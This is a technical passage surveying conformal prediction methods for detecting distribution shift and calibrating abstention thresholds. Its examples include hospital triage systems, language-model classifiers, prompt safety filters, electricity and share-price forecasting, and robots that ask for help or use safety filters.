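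Small increases in risk take longer to detect under any of these tests. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of one such method is longer when the rise in loss is smaller. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes another test for an excessive rise in average risk, designed to shorten the delay while still limiting false alarms.

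### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale uses the betting idea to test exchangeability itself. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current one, like wealth in a fair game. For each new labelled case, the hospital computes a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new case's score, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the true labels start scoring higher, small p-values become more common.

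One simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when p is evenly spread between 0 and 1. A p-value of 0.02 increases the wealth by 48 per cent, and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40 per cent. At the harder site in the earlier normal example, where all scores rise by one standard deviation, the wealth grows by about 23 per cent per case. A bettor who splits the initial wealth between this bet and the opposite one (0.5 + p) would reach 100 after about 25 cases. If the cases were exchangeable, the bettor's wealth would reach 100 at most 1 per cent of the time.

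The easier site in that example would trigger the same alarm just as quickly, even though its coverage is 99 per cent, because the martingale tests whether the scores have changed, not whether the system makes more errors.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, reduce such alarms by weighting the scores. Their system runs two martingales:

1. One uses only the inputs. If it detects a change, the system starts estimating likelihood ratios between old and new inputs.
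2. The other uses the scores of the true labels. Once the first has detected a change, this one weights the old cases by the estimated ratios when it computes each p-value, and the prediction sets use the same weights.

If the weights account for a change in the inputs, the weighted p-values remain evenly spread and trigger no alarm. An alarm from the second martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed. If both martingales detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct.

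Prinster and colleagues took data from a US survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th test case in a way that did not reduce coverage. The unweighted martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. The prediction intervals became narrower while coverage stayed on target. They also brightened some of the images in a set of photographs. The weighted martingale did not raise an alarm for mild or moderate brightening, but it did when about 70 per cent of the images were brightened at the strongest level.

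It also detected harmful changes faster than tracking the error rate did. The table shows the average detection delay when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1 per cent. Both methods monitored weighted prediction sets.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Risk tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 cases | 537 cases |
| Bicycle hire | 190 cases | 603 cases |
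| Superconductors | 173 cases | 803 cases |

The weighted martingale is faster, but its alarm is less specific. It could reject its hypothesis even when a change in the relation between inputs and labels makes cases easier. A shift counts as "harmless" here if reweighting can correct for it, though the correction may require more abstention. Risk tracking is more relevant for a hospital that cares mainly about wrong answers.

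The supporting theorem was also corrected, after Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations. Its first four versions stated that the weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are correct. The corrected version adds the condition that new cases may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. The covariate-shift hypothesis used in the experiments meets this condition.

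### Systems that test, abstain and adapt

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods for language models that choose from a list of options, such as topics for a news story. The system predicts the risk of error from signals such as the model's confidence, and uses Learn then Test to certify a threshold for selective risk with 90 per cent confidence. It also monitors incoming decisions for shift, and can retrain the model when labelled cases arrive.

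They tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on nine kinds of shifted data, with three training runs each, making 27 tests per model. A violation is a test in which more than 10 per cent of answers were wrong. The table gives averages at α = 0.1, with the smaller model's result first in each cell.

| Method | Abstention rate | Wrong among answers | Violations out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets with one label | 46%, 26% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |
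| Model's highest probability, certified | 57%, 45% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified | 62%, 44% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |
| Full system | 67%, 40% | 5.2%, 6.2% | 4, 6 |

Only the certified thresholds are designed to limit selective risk, and their guarantee does not cover shifted data. Most of the improvement came from the learned score, and the full system did no better overall than its simpler version.

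At α = 0.05, the full system abstained on all shifted inputs with the smaller model and on 98.6 per cent with the larger one. In five of the six runs, it also abstained on every input from the familiar tasks. It had no violations, but Saeed and colleagues rightly call that result vacuous. For some tasks, no threshold could have helped. On two sets of customer and financial messages with many possible labels, the smaller model got 30 to 60 per cent wrong even among the twentieth of its decisions it was most confident about.

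The stream monitors used no true labels, and each worked only for some kinds of shift. A monitor that measured how far inputs were from the reference data detected 97 to 98 per cent of shifts to new subjects or new types of request, within about 12 cases on average, but missed almost every change in how common the labels were. A test on the frequencies of the predicted labels detected 95 to 99 per cent of these label changes, after about 36 cases, but its false alarm rate was 6 to 10 per cent, above the target of 5 per cent.

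After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold. On a set of exam questions, the smaller model answered 9 per cent of inputs, compared with 18 per cent under a simpler system that kept one threshold, and 44 per cent of streams violated the 10 per cent limit, compared with 98 per cent. On requests that often fitted none of the options, it answered 5 per cent of inputs, compared with 14 per cent under the simpler system, but 38 per cent of streams violated the limit, compared with 20 per cent. Answering fewer of these requests did not make the answers better, as in the earlier example of ten questions.

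New labels helped on some tasks. Saeed and colleagues retrained the model on 300 cases from each new task and certified a new threshold on 160 others. The smaller model then answered 44.5 per cent of the same requests, and 4.5 per cent of those answers were wrong. On the financial messages, it answered only five of 400 and got two wrong. On the original tasks, 11.6 per cent of its answers were now wrong, which was above the limit. The system keeps a retrained model only if it does significantly better on 80 held-out cases. It rejected all three updates of the larger model on the financial messages because the gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to confirm with so few cases.

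Detecting a shift does not ensure that the adjustment after it will work. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, using a monitor that compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and needs no labels. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 simulated streams, but in 106 of them it did so before the shift began or also raised one on a matching stream without any shift. The shifts were large because the reference prompts were harmless and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful.

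After an alarm, the system reweighted its calibration cases using a classifier trained to tell old prompts from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, this trained classifier separated the two groups perfectly, and every calibration case received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights cancel out, so the reweighting did almost nothing. When Llama Guard, one of the four, classified reworded harmful prompts, its coverage fell from 89 to 17.5 per cent, and reweighting raised it only to 19 per cent. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which is normally a good sign but here only reflected the equal weights.

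The system missed true labels instead of abstaining because Leong fixed the new prompt's weight at 1. Tibshirani and colleagues use the new input's own likelihood ratio. With perfect separation, that ratio would have been at Leong's upper limit of 10, against a calibration total of 30. This would have put 25 per cent of the total weight at infinity, which exceeds α = 0.1, so the system would have abstained on everything.

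Compressing the classifier's inputs to 32 numbers made the groups harder to separate. On a collection of real attempts to bypass safety rules, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent and raised coverage for another classifier, ShieldGemma, from 69 to 89.5 per cent. But Leong did not measure abstention rates, so the higher coverage may have come from abstaining far more often. Also, all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. This is not covariate shift, so the theory behind the weights did not apply.

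### What an alarm can justify

The right response to an alarm depends on what the test measured. An alarm based on inputs or model scores shows that the data have changed, which justifies collecting labels. The threshold may still work, however, as Lee's shift tests on the supply-chain tasks illustrated.

A conformal martingale uses true labels, so its alarm is evidence that the old calibration cases no longer represent the new ones. The hospital should then recalibrate, even though errors may have become rarer, because the original guarantee no longer has a basis. An alarm from risk tracking is more serious because it shows that the error rate has risen by more than the hospital agreed to tolerate. That justifies suspending the system's answers until the hospital sets a new threshold.

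The new threshold should be calibrated on cases that arrive after the alarm. The cases that triggered the alarm probably include an unlucky run of high scores, so calibrating on them would tend to set the threshold too high. Until the hospital has enough new cases for a finite threshold, the system has to abstain on every case.

Suspending the system makes these labels easier to collect, because doctors then review every patient. While the system is answering, a hospital may never discover that a patient was wrongly released, so it has to check a random sample of the answers to monitor selective risk. If doctors check one answer in twenty and the error rate rises to 20 per cent, the betting test above needs about 25 checked answers to detect this. By then, the system has given about 500 answers, about 100 of them wrong.

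The absence of an alarm is weak evidence when there are few labels. If the error rate had doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, the same test would typically need about 300 checked answers to raise an alarm, so 100 without one would be little reassurance. If the site keeps changing, a new pilot may also be out of date by the time its outcomes are known, and the hospital would have to keep adjusting the threshold as new outcomes arrive.

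## Updating the threshold after each outcome

A hospital that learns each case's true outcome soon after the system's decision can update the threshold as it goes, raising it after each missed label and lowering it slightly after each covered one. The average error then approaches the target on any sequence of cases, with no assumption about how the site relates to earlier ones. However, this guarantee applies only to the long-run average, and a system can meet it while abstaining on every case.

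### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the usual calibration recipe but replace the fixed α with a level αₜ that changes from case to case:

1. For case t, compute the threshold with αₜ in place of α.
2. When the outcome arrives, set errₜ to 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and to 0 if it did not.
3. Set the next level to αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a fixed step size.

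With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which raises the threshold. A covered label raises the level by 0.0005. One miss therefore offsets nine covered labels, so the level stays steady only if the system misses a tenth of the true labels.

The level can fall below 0, which makes the threshold infinite and includes every label in the set, or rise above 1, which makes the set empty. The rule also requires each case's outcome before the next decision, even if the system abstained, so it does not apply as it stands when outcomes are late or missing.

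The proof that the average error approaches α uses no probability:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A single update moves it by less than γ. Once it is below 0, the set contains every label, so the system cannot miss and the next update raises the level. Once it is above 1, the set is empty, so the system must miss and the next update lowers the level.
2. Adding up the first T updates gives α_(T+1) = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
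3. Rearranging, average error − α = (α₁ − α_(T+1)) / (γT).
4. By step 1, the top of this fraction is at most max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size. The deviation is therefore at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT), which shrinks to zero as T grows.

The argument holds even if an adversary picks each outcome after seeing the prediction set, or if the developer retrains the model along the way.

### Share prices and election night

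Gibbs and Candès first predicted the daily volatility of share prices, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. They refitted a standard volatility model each day on the previous 1,250 trading days and took the threshold from the scores of the same period. They compared updating the level with γ = 0.005 against keeping it fixed at 0.1, measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days.

Coverage strayed far from 90 per cent when the level was fixed, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, it varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main results because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive level performed well on all 12 stocks they tested.

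Dividing each prediction error by the predicted volatility kept the scores fairly stable over time. Without this division, coverage under the adaptive rule varied much more.

In the second experiment, Gibbs and Candès predicted Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 election. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west to imitate the order in which results arrive. With the fixed level, coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped sharply at changes of time zone, but with the adaptive level it stayed near 90 per cent.

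Both experiments gave the rule thousands of outcomes. Gibbs and Candès chose a step size of γ = 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it adapt. Under a simplified model of drift, they show that the best step size grows with the square root of the drift. If the ideal level moves by 0.0002 per case on average, their formula gives γ = 0.02, but a developer would not know this drift in advance.

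### What a site gets from a short visit

With α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the limit on the deviation after T cases is 181/T. The limit is 0.018 after 10,000 cases. After 200 cases it is 0.905, which excludes no possible error rate, because an error rate can't differ from 0.1 by more than 0.9.

The same proof gives a tighter limit if the hospital cares only about too many misses. The level starts at 0.1 and cannot fall below −0.005, so the system can make at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses beyond the permitted tenth of cases. In 200 cases, that allows up to 41 misses, an error rate of 20.5 per cent.

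The harder site from the earlier example, where normally distributed scores all rise by one standard deviation, is a typical case rather than a worst case. If the calibration scores still come from the old hospital, the error rate starts at 39 per cent and, ignoring random variation, takes about 110 cases to fall to 15 per cent. By then the system has missed about 27 true labels, compared with 42 if the threshold had not moved.

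A simpler version of the method updates the score threshold itself:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α).

With η = 0.01, each miss adds 0.009 to q and each covered label subtracts 0.001. If a site needs a threshold 0.3 higher than the starting one, the system must miss at least 34 labels to reach it. If it misses 40 per cent of labels, this takes 100 cases. A camera location that supplies only 30 photographs would never reach its threshold. With η = 0.1, four misses would be enough, but the threshold would also jump after every chance miss.

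A developer whose system is used briefly at many sites could carry the threshold from one site to the next. The average error over all sites would approach 10 per cent, but the error at each kind of site could stay above or below that. Suppose half the sites are like the harder one and half like the easier one, whose scores are one standard deviation lower than at the calibration hospital. With small steps and short visits, q stays near 1.85, and the system misses 20 per cent of labels at hard sites and 0.2 per cent at easy ones.

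The alternative is to restart at every site. The limit of 21 extra misses then applies to each site separately and does not improve as the number of sites grows. If each site has 100 cases, the bound permits 31 misses at each.

### Exact coverage with no answers

A system can achieve 90 per cent coverage without looking at any data by including every label in nine prediction sets out of ten and no label in the tenth. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, note that alternating between full and empty sets in this way always meets the coverage requirement. An abstaining system passes the case to a person whenever the set is full or empty, so it would meet its coverage target exactly while abstaining on every case.

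Adaptive conformal inference can come close to this pattern. Suppose patients at a new hospital have a condition that a two-label model always rules out, with more confidence than in any of its calibration errors. Any finite threshold then excludes the true label. Starting from α₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, the system misses 23 labels in a row before the level falls below 0. From then on, it typically issues nine full sets, which bring the level back up to 0, and then misses again. The long-run error rate is 10 per cent, as the method guarantees, but the system abstains on at least nine cases in ten and any answer it gives is wrong.

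At an easy site, the rule can instead cause abstentions by making prediction sets empty. If a two-label model is right on 99 per cent of cases, its wrong guesses can cause misses on at most 1 per cent of cases. To bring coverage down to 90 per cent, the update must lower the threshold until at least 9 per cent of sets are empty.

A developer can avoid these empty sets by counting only wrong answers as errors when updating the confidence threshold λ. A wrong answer adds η(1 − α) to λ, and a correct answer or an abstention subtracts ηα. Once λ reaches 1, the system answers nothing and so cannot be wrong, so the upper half of the proof still holds. With α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.8, the system can give at most 21 wrong answers beyond a tenth of all cases. The developer should set a floor for λ, because a long run of correct answers could otherwise lower it so far that raising it again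 would take many errors. This rule bounds the joint error but not the selective risk.

Interval width is harder to guarantee than coverage. Principato and Stoltz cite a 2026 proof by Srinivas that no method can guarantee usefully narrow intervals on arbitrary sequences. Their own strategy always meets the coverage requirement in the long run and gives narrower intervals if the data are more regular. For exchangeable data, the average width approaches that of ordinary conformal prediction. After a single shift to a new, stable distribution, it approaches the width of the narrowest available interval with enough coverage under that distribution. If nothing restricts the outcomes, the target width is the full range of possible values. These results hold in the limit of many cases, so they do not help at a site with 200 cases.

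### Infinite sets in practice

A large step can push the level below 0 even at an ordinary site. With γ = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.09, so two misses in a row take it from 0.1 to −0.08. Each covered case then raises it by 0.01. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is infinite at any level below 0.01, so the system abstains on the next nine cases.

In *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) predicted half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales with two forecasting models and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Adaptive conformal inference covered 89.9 per cent of outcomes with either model. That figure does not show that at least 5 per cent of the intervals were infinite with a simple autoregressive model, and at least 10 per cent with a Transformer, a type of neural network.

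For Amazon's share price, coverage drifted around the target when the step size γ was 0.005. Increasing γ to 0.1 kept coverage very close to 90 per cent, but the method did this by frequently producing infinite intervals.

Capping the threshold at the largest score seen so far is an obvious repair, but it invalidates the proof because the system can then miss even when the level is below 0. In one comparison on the Amazon data, the capped version covered 89.0 per cent of outcomes with an average interval width of 115, while updating the score threshold directly covered 88.7 per cent with an average width of 70.

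Direct updates avoid infinite intervals for numerical outcomes because each update changes the threshold by a limited amount. They help less with classification. If a label's score is one minus its predicted probability, no label can score above 1, so a threshold of 1 already includes every label.

### Smaller steps and learned steps

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that if the step is fixed and α is a rational number, the threshold's true coverage is 0 infinitely often and 1 infinitely often. This holds even when the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the model never changes. It happens because a run of misses long enough to push the threshold past every possible score eventually occurs, however unlikely it is. This may take a very long time. With η = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.8, five misses in a row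 are needed, and the probability of that at any given point is below 1 in 100,000 if the miss rate is at most 10 per cent.

They shrink the step over time, for example with ηₜ = t^(−0.6). On independent data with a single correct threshold, q then converges to that threshold. On arbitrary data, the average error still approaches α, but more slowly than with a fixed step. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the steps never increase, the average error after T cases differs from α by at most (1 + η₁)/(η_T × T), where η₁ and η_T are the first and last steps. The table gives this bound for three choices of step, along with the earlier bound for adaptive conformal inference.

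| Rule | 50 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, γ = 0.005 | 3.62 | 0.905 | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| Score threshold, η = 0.01 | 2.02 | 0.505 | 0.101 | 0.010 |
| Score threshold, η = 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.105 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Score threshold, ηₜ = t^(−0.6) | 0.42 | 0.240 | 0.126 | 0.050 |

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the decaying step with a fixed step of 0.05 on electricity demand and on shuffled ImageNet photographs. They estimated each threshold's true coverage on held-out cases. This coverage stayed close to 90 per cent with the decaying step but kept oscillating with the fixed step. But average coverage over windows of 1,000 cases was steadier with the fixed step. After a chance run of misses, the fixed step produces an overly large set, which restores the average without making that set more useful.

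A decaying step is a poor choice for a system that moves to a new site after many cases. After 10,000 cases, the step is about 0.004, so raising the threshold by 0.3 takes at least 84 misses. The developer can reset the step when the data change, and the long-run guarantee still holds if resets become rare relative to the number of cases. Resetting for every visit of 50 cases is too frequent to meet this condition.

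One version resets the step automatically after ten misses or 30 covered cases in a row. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on about 3,000 time series from the M4 forecasting collection, with a 90 per cent coverage target. They also tested DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès that learns the step size by giving more weight to sizes that have worked well.

| Method | Coverage | Infinite sets |
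|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| Decaying step | 90.0% | 0.7% |
| Decaying step with resets | 88.5% | 0.5% |
| DtACI | 89.5% | 3.7% |

Learning the step size did not prevent infinite sets. DtACI produced the most, probably because it updates the level, which can go outside the range from 0 to 1, while the other three methods update the score threshold. Resetting produced the fewest, but its coverage was 1.5 points below the target.

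### Conformal PID control

Engineers use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers to keep a quantity such as temperature near a set value. The 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues applies the same idea to the error rate. The threshold has three components:

- The proportional part is the score-threshold update above, which reacts to the latest outcome.
- The integral part adds a correction based on the total number of misses so far beyond the permitted share. The correction grows steeply as this total becomes large.
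- The derivative part is a second model, the scorecaster, which forecasts how high the next score is likely to be.

The average error approaches α whatever the scorecaster predicts, because the integral part eventually outweighs bad forecasts. In the experiments, this part is a tangent function that becomes infinite when the excess of misses is too large. The guarantee therefore still relies on full sets, which include every label. For example, with α = 0.1 and the settings suggested for guaranteeing at least 80 per cent coverage after 10,000 cases, the threshold becomes infinite if the system has missed 54 of its first 200 labels.

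A good scorecaster can prevent many of these misses. On the electricity data, PID control covered 90 per cent of outcomes with no infinite intervals and a median interval width of 0.18, compared with 0.41 to 0.43 for adaptive conformal inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to the scorecaster, which learned the daily pattern in the forecasting model's errors.

They also adjusted official four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, aiming for 80 per cent coverage. During ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, the official intervals missed eight times and the PID intervals three times. The scorecaster used cases, deaths and past forecast errors from all 50 states, and other states were having similar waves at about the same time. Over the whole period, coverage rose from 82 to 86 per cent, while the average interval width grew by 37 per cent.

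A new hospital could benefit in the same way if other hospitals were seeing the same change and reporting outcomes. But if the scores follow no predictable pattern, the scorecaster only adds noise. In some of the share-price experiments, it made coverage and interval widths less stable. The best settings also depend on the kind of change. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers because controllers with different settings respond differently after a sudden change.

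### Guarantees for short windows and for groups

The summing argument applies to any window of consecutive cases, wherever it starts. With γ = 0.005, the level can change by at most 1.01 over a window, so the number of misses differs from its target by at most 1.01/0.005 = 202. In every window of 2,000 cases, the error rate is therefore within about 10 percentage points of the target. With γ = 0.1, the same bound holds for windows of 120 cases, but the system issues many more full sets.

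Strongly adaptive methods, such as one that Bhatnagar and colleagues proposed in 2023, aim to do well over every window at once. They bound the regret for each window, which is the method's loss minus the loss of the best fixed threshold for that window. The loss grows with the distance between the threshold and the true label's score. At α = 0.1, it is nine times as large when the threshold is too low as when it is too high by the same amount.

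Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that a bound on this regret does not by itself guarantee coverage. For instance, if every true label scores 0.500, a threshold of 0.499 misses all of them, but the loss per case is only 0.0009.

Multivalid methods address the trick of alternating between full and empty prediction sets to reach the coverage target. They control coverage separately for groups of cases and for ranges of the threshold, under smoothness conditions on the scores. Coverage is 100 per cent among cases with an infinite threshold, which receive full sets, and zero among cases with empty sets. Since neither rate matches the 90 per cent target, a system that uses the trick fails the multivalid requirement even if its overall coverage is exactly 90 per cent.

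This stricter requirement needs more data. Five patient groups and ten threshold ranges make 50 combinations, so a site with 200 cases has an average of four per combination. With four cases, the error rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Measuring each combination's coverage with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points would take about 100 cases per combination, or 5,000 in all.

### What a tight long-run guarantee costs

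A developer rarely knows whether a new site will differ from the old ones. If it does not, frequent corrections to the threshold only add noise. Gui and colleagues ask how tightly a method can control its long-run error on every possible sequence before this noise becomes costly. They require that after any number of cases T,

|average error − α| ≤ κT^(−β),

where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step corresponds to β = 1.

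They compare the method, on independent cases from a single distribution, with an ideal one that knows this distribution and always has exactly the right coverage. The two methods disagree when only one of them covers the true label. For continuous scores, the smallest achievable expected number of disagreements grows like √T if β is at most 1/2, and like T^β if β is larger. Ordinary conformal prediction already has an expected number of disagreements of order √T, because it has to learn the threshold from data. Requiring control up to β = 1/2 therefore does not change the growth rate, but requiring tighter control does.

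Chance variation explains why the change occurs at 1/2. At α = 0.1, even the ideal threshold misses 1,000 labels in 10,000 cases only on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The second column of the table shows how far the number of misses may be from 1,000 when κ = 1. The other columns give the growth rates at T = 10,000 without constant factors, so they are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

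| β | Permitted deviation from 1,000 misses | Lowest possible cost | Cost with decaying steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 631 | 100 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 631 | 2,512 |

At β = 0.7, the permitted deviation is smaller than the ordinary variation, so the method must often override a threshold that is already correct. Decaying steps perform worse than necessary at every β between 0 and 1, because each outcome moves the threshold even when it needs no correction.

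The method that achieves the lowest growth rate runs ordinary conformal prediction on all past cases and tracks the number of misses. It issues a full set if one more miss would break the upper limit, and an empty set if one more covered label would break the lower limit. Otherwise it leaves the conformal set unchanged. In simulations with 250,000 cases, Gui and colleagues found that these interventions barely hurt performance at β = 0.3, and that the method performed better than decaying steps at all three values of β in the table.

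At β = 1/2 and κ = 1, this method allows at most 34 misses in the first 200 cases, compared with 41 for adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005. This tighter limit makes the sets only slightly less informative, but that holds only when the data come from one distribution. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

At the harder site, the same method would abstain on most cases. If the old cases far outnumber the new ones, the ordinary threshold barely moves, and 39 per cent of the sets it produces still omit the true label. To reduce the long-run error to 10 per cent, the method must replace about 74 per cent of its sets with full ones. The other 26 per cent still use the old threshold and omit the true label at the same 39 per cent rate.

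## Robots and world models whose actions change the data

Unlike a classifier's answers, a robot's actions change what it sees next. This breaks exchangeability in two ways. First, each step within an episode (one attempt at a task) depends on the steps before it. If the robot knocks over a cup at step 40, the cup is still on its side at step 41. Second, the threshold affects the robot's behaviour. If a developer changes the threshold so that the robot keeps further away from people, the robot takes different routes, and the old calibration data no longer represent the places it visits.

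Many such systems use a world model, a learned predictor of what follows an action. Given a camera image and a proposed arm movement, for example, it might predict that a block will slide to the left. A world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data, so its predictions need an abstention threshold too.

### Calibrating on episodes instead of steps

Suppose an episode has 200 steps, and the robot halts whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold that 1 per cent of normal steps exceed. If the steps were independent, about 13 per cent of normal episodes (0.99²⁰⁰) would have no false alarm, and the robot would halt in the other 87 per cent. Real steps are dependent, so the share of normal episodes in which the robot halts could be anywhere from 1 per cent, if all the false alarms fall in the same few episodes, to 100 per cent, if every episode has two.

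The solution is to treat each episode as one case and score it by its worst step:

1. Run n calibration episodes and score every step.
2. Take the highest score in each episode as the episode's score.
3. Compute q from the n episode scores with the ordinary recipe.
4. Use q at every step of a new episode.

If the episodes are exchangeable, then with probability at least 1 − α, the worst step of a new episode scores at most q, and so does every other step. This holds however the steps within an episode depend on each other.

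At α = 0.1 this takes at least nine episodes, and an episode of 10,000 steps still counts as one. A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each of the 200 steps and divide the permitted error equally among them. That also allows for any dependence between steps, but each threshold would have an error level of 0.0005 and need at least 1,999 episodes.

Longer episodes need higher thresholds. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, q was 1.28 at the calibration hospital. If each of 200 steps had an independent score from that distribution, episode-level calibration would raise q to 3.28.

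### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used episode-level calibration in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step. The model writes four candidate steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five, and the probability it gives each option determines that option's score. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose from the set, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

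This design also prevents the threshold from changing which states the robot reaches before the first miss, when a set omits the right option. Until then, the robot takes the right action at every step, either alone or after asking, provided that the person it asks always chooses correctly. It therefore reaches the same kind of states as in the calibration episodes, where all the earlier actions were also correct. Before a miss, the threshold changes only how often the robot asks, and the guarantee already counts any episode with a miss as a failure.

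Ren and colleagues tested the system on two real robots. One sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, though the model had only partial information about them. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it followed ambiguous requests such as putting "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one. The kitchen tasks had a single planning step.

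| Task | Method | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Sorting | No help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Kitchen | No help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but the robot completed fewer kitchen tasks than it planned correctly. The guarantee does not cover the arm's execution of the plans.

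In the sorting task, the robot finished only 8 per cent of trials without help, although the model alone would have planned 41 per cent of them correctly. Requests for help accumulate over an episode just as false alarms do. If each of the three items takes one step and the requests are independent, a 58 per cent chance of asking at each step leads to a request in 93 per cent of trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in the kitchen task, without running the robot, the share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent, but the help rate rose from 67 to 86 per cent.

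In all of these environments, Ren and colleagues drew the test scenarios from the same distributions as the calibration scenarios. For a real home, they suggest collecting calibration data with the person who will use the robot, which amounts to a labelled pilot. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took them about four hours.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) cites a later method that applies conformal prediction to language-based planning for several robots. Later systems also use episode-level calibration for robots that do not plan in language.

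### Safety filters that know when a world model is guessing

A safety filter checks each action before the robot takes it and replaces dangerous ones. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built one in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. It uses a world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. The filter also learns a safety value for each state, which measures how far from failure the robot can stay if it acts as safely as possible. If an action would lead to a low-value state, the robot takes an action chosen by a fallback policy instead.

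This fails when the world model is wrong. In one example, the model's training data contained no cases of a car entering a dangerous area. The model predicted that a car entering one would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have allowed the manoeuvre. Seo and colleagues therefore also treat a very uncertain prediction as a failure. They measure uncertainty by training several small networks to predict the next latent state and comparing their predictions. They subtract the randomness that each network predicts, so that the measure reflects missing knowledge rather than noise.

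They calibrate the uncertainty threshold on whole episodes. For the block task below, they took the 95 per cent quantile of the uncertainties within each episode and then the 95 per cent quantile of those values across 100 episodes. This is the same calculation as the split method of Duchi and colleagues, with episodes in place of sites. Using the highest uncertainty in each episode had made the threshold so high, because the estimates were noisy, that the filter accepted transitions unlike any in the training data. The quantile method can allow ten false alarms in a normal 200-step episode. That would be too many if each one halted the robot, but here an alarm only brings in the fallback policy for that action.

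The guarantee covers false alarms in familiar episodes. It does not bound how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none.

In a car simulation whose training data contained no states from the unsafe region, setting the filter's threshold too high did far more harm than setting it too low. With the calibrated threshold, the filter classed 5 per cent of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56 per cent. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states classed as safe from 93 to 85 per cent.

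Seo and colleagues then tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table compares no filter, a filter for known failures only, and the full filter, which also avoids uncertain predictions. Dreamer and Diffusion Policy are learned controllers that propose the arm's actions. The harder version varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks.

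| Controller and version | Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, standard | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Dreamer, standard | Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Dreamer, standard | Full | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Dreamer, harder | None | 48% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Dreamer, harder | Known failures | 51% | 49% | 0% | 16% |
| Dreamer, harder | Full | 64% | 22% | 14% | 40% |
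| Diffusion Policy, harder | None | 17% | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, harder | Full | 38% | 31% | 31% | 22% |

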